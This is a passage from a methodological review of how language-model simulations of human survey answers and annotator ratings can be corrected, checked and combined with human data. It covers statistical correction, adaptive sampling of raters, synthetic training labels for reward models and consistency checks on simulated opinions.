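The gains in practice have been near the bottom of this range. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini and three small open models to simulate answers to three US survey questions, about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. The uncorrected averages were off by 35% to 86%, depending on how the answers were simulated. Correcting them with 100 human answers and a tuned weight reduced the error to between 3% and 5%. But the tuned weights averaged only 0.05 to 0.30, so the corrected estimates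 relied mostly on the human answers. At best, adding simulated answers was equivalent to having 14% more human answers, and the average gain for each method was 1% to 7%. With the weight set to λ = 1, the estimates were less precise than those from the human answers alone.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found that correction can also make a good estimate slightly worse. They used a South Korean survey in which 1,466 people rated the accuracy of claims about COVID-19, and drew 74 of those people as the human sample. For false claims, the true average rating was 2.04 on a four-point scale. Correction moved one simulator's average from 1.77 to 2.12, but it also moved a more accurate simulator's from 2.01 to 2.12. All four prompted simulators ended up at 2.11 or 2.12, which suggests the 74 people happened to give slightly high ratings.

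Correction barely helped models that Choi and colleagues had fine-tuned on answers from the same 74 people. A model that has memorized those answers shows no error on them, so they can't be used to estimate its bias. A developer who wants both fine-tuning and correction has to split the human ratings between them. Krsteski and colleagues did this with 1,000 answers and got the lowest error by using 20% for fine-tuning and 80% for correction.

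A correction for the whole population can also fail within subgroups. On the diet question, it reduced the error in six of seven subgroups but raised the error for women from 4.6% to 7.3%.

### When the target is a spread

Subtracting 0.11 from every simulated rating would correct the average but leave the variance unchanged. To estimate the spread, a developer has to apply the correction to a measure of spread.

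To correct a distribution, the developer can correct the share of ratings at each point of the scale. For the share of 5s, the developer records each rating as 1 if it is a 5 and 0 otherwise, then corrects the average. The same method applies to the other points. The corrected shares add up to 1 if every point has the same λ, but some can be negative when there are few human ratings.

At least two people must rate each item in the human sample to correct the simulated disagreement within items. If their ratings are y₁ and y₂, then (y₁ − y₂)² / 2 is an unbiased estimate of that item's variance. The developer computes the same quantity for pairs of simulated raters and corrects its average in the usual way. Correcting the covariance between ratings of two responses requires people who have rated both.

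These calculations give the average spread over many items. For the distribution of ratings on one response, the sample consists of raters instead of items, and r is the correlation between simulated and real ratings across people. Wang and colleagues found that a single demographic trait explained at most 6.2% of the variation in each text's ratings. With a perfect simulation based on such a trait, 100 human raters would give an estimate only as precise as about 107 would without it. More informative profiles could increase the precision further.

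*Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) proposes using a model's whole stated distribution instead of its single best guess, which may make the corrected estimate more precise. The estimate still describes a population, and the individual simulated ratings remain uncorrected.

### Sending human raters where models fail

A random sample of human raters may include few members of a small group, and that may also be the group whose ratings the model predicts least accurately. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) presents an adaptive method for this problem. The method starts with a random sample of human ratings and uses it to learn which kinds of annotators the model predicts badly. It then requests more ratings from those kinds of annotators, and gives less weight to ratings that were more likely to be selected so that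 the extra sampling doesn't distort the averages.

Each test used 1,000 ratings of politeness or offensiveness, of which the method could use 200. GPT-5.2 did worst on annotators aged 50 and over, so the method collected more ratings from them than random sampling did, with an average of 12.2 instead of 9.2 for politeness and 25.8 instead of 21.6 for offensiveness. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

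| Method | Politeness, all ages | Politeness, 50+ | Offensiveness, all ages | Offensiveness, 50+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 7.5 | 11.5 | 20.1 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5.2 with example ratings | 7.5 | 16.3 | 14.2 | 24.5 |
| Correction, random sampling | 6.4 | 13.6 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Correction, adaptive sampling | 7.1 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 |

The adaptive method redistributes human ratings without reducing how many a developer needs. It slightly reduced the error for the oldest group but increased it for the others, so the error across all ages was higher than with random sampling. For offensiveness, the error for people aged 18 to 34 rose from 2.4 to 7.3 points. Most of the improvement over GPT-5.2 on offensiveness came from the correction itself. On politeness, GPT-5.2 with no human ratings was nearly as accurate for the oldest group as the adaptive method.

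The method has no advantage when a model is equally wrong about every group. Mehrotra and colleagues found such equal error on two other datasets, one about irony and one about hate speech in tweets on Brexit, and did not run the method on them. Their error predictor also can't distinguish a group that the model misjudges from one whose members disagree with each other. Both groups need more ratings for a precise average, but only the model's misjudgment is evidence of bias.

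A developer can also assign more human raters to the questions whose simulated ratings are hardest to correct. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) uses earlier surveys to predict which new questions these will be.

### Training on human and synthetic ratings together

Correction produces estimates, but training a reward model requires individual ratings. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) tests whether synthetic ratings can fill gaps in human data. Its model predicts each annotator's rating from the text and the annotator's identity and demographics. The model contains several small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each input to the two or three that best suit the text and annotator.

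Language models given demographic personas generated the synthetic ratings. Llama 3.3 70B was the most accurate overall, but it didn't always beat the simplest baseline, which predicts the dataset's average rating every time. The table shows the average absolute error, on a three-point scale for chatbot safety and five-point scales for the other tasks.

| Task | Llama 3.3 70B with personas | Always the average rating | Did adding synthetic ratings help? |
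|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety (DICES-350) | 0.49 | 0.83 | Yes |
| Offensiveness | 0.78 | 0.82 | Yes |
| Politeness | 0.93 | 0.85 | Little or not at all |
| Doctor–patient communication | 1.02 | 0.87 | No |

The researchers tried training on synthetic ratings before human ones, mixing the two equally, and mixing them with more weight on synthetic ratings that seemed trustworthy or came from rare groups. Equal and weighted mixing both helped on safety and offensiveness, where random personas worked better than personas chosen to represent different viewpoints.

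Xu and colleagues suggest that synthetic ratings help most when people disagree a lot. But annotators agreed equally little on offensiveness and doctor–patient communication (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.287 for both), and synthetic ratings helped only on offensiveness. Judging from the table, a simpler explanation may be that synthetic ratings help when they are more accurate than the average rating. Four tasks are too few to confirm this, but a developer can make the same comparison before training.

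The experiment also leaves the effect on disagreement unclear, because it measured the error in individual ratings, which can fall even if the predictions become more alike. On these four tasks, 85% to 92% of annotators appeared in both the training and test data, so the results mostly concern new texts judged by raters who were already in the training data.

### Checks before collecting many human ratings

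A developer can reject some bad simulations before paying for a large human sample. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, AAAI 2026) proposes two kinds of cheap checks that, unlike the alternative annotator test, don't require people to label the same items as the model. In the study, nine models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5-mini, rated how much harm various claims could do to specific groups on a six-point scale, answering as men, as women and as an average person.

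The logical check compares these answers with one another. If simulated men rate a claim 2 and simulated women rate it 4, the average for a population of men and women can't be 5. The weak version requires the average person's rating to fall between the other two on most claims. The strong version requires the same mix of men and women to explain the average person's ratings on every claim in a topic. On four divisive topics, only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt passed the weak version at a threshold of 80% of claims, and 19 passed the strong version.

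Models that show little difference between men and women will often fail the weak version by chance. If a model answers all three prompts in the same way, the average person's result will fall between the other two only about a third of the time. Some of these failures may therefore reflect a missing gender gap and sampling noise more than faulty logic.

The other check compares simulated gender gaps with what informed people expect. Men and women should agree on obvious claims such as "A circle is round" and differ on claims about abortion. No model met both expectations. One version of GPT-3.5 produced a gap of 0.45 points on the obvious claims and 3.42 on abortion, while GPT-4 produced almost no gap on either. In a comparison with about 1,600 human ratings, the GPT-3.5 models also exaggerated gender differences on several less divisive topics, and the other six models understated them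 on most of the divisive ones.

Neumann and colleagues also tried to improve one GPT-3.5 version with 40 human-rated claims. Fine-tuning made the model meet every expectation about gender gaps but lowered its score on the weak logical check from 44% to 19%. Adding the most similar rated claims to the prompt raised that score to 88%, but the model then failed the strong check on every topic. None of the variants passed every test. Passing would not have shown that a simulation is accurate, because both checks measure group averages, not the spread within each group.

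### Matching the method to the use

Of the uses for a simulated pool, screening items requires the least accuracy. A developer can use the pool to decide which responses should get more human raters, and its errors then mostly lead to wasted effort or missed divisive items. The developer can estimate how many divisive items the pool misses by having people rate a random sample of the unflagged ones. If none of 300 sampled items divides people, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged items do. However, models have been so poor at predicting when people will disagree about which chatbot response is better that screening these comparisons may save little effort.

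The best-supported way to estimate group averages is to correct the simulated ratings with ratings from a random sample of people in each group. When the budget covers only a few human ratings per item, a model's own estimate is a reasonable substitute, provided that its bias for that group was small when checked on other items.

Simulated ratings are hardest to correct when they are used as training labels, because the corrected average can be right while every label is wrong. If a model rates half the responses 0.2 too high and the other half 0.2 too low, its average needs no correction, but a reward model trained on those ratings would learn both errors. Simulated ratings can supplement human ones where they improve predictions of human ratings held out of training. For a pluralistic reward model, the held-out ratings should include several people per item and several items per person,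 so that the test also covers how much people disagree on an item and how their ratings relate across items.
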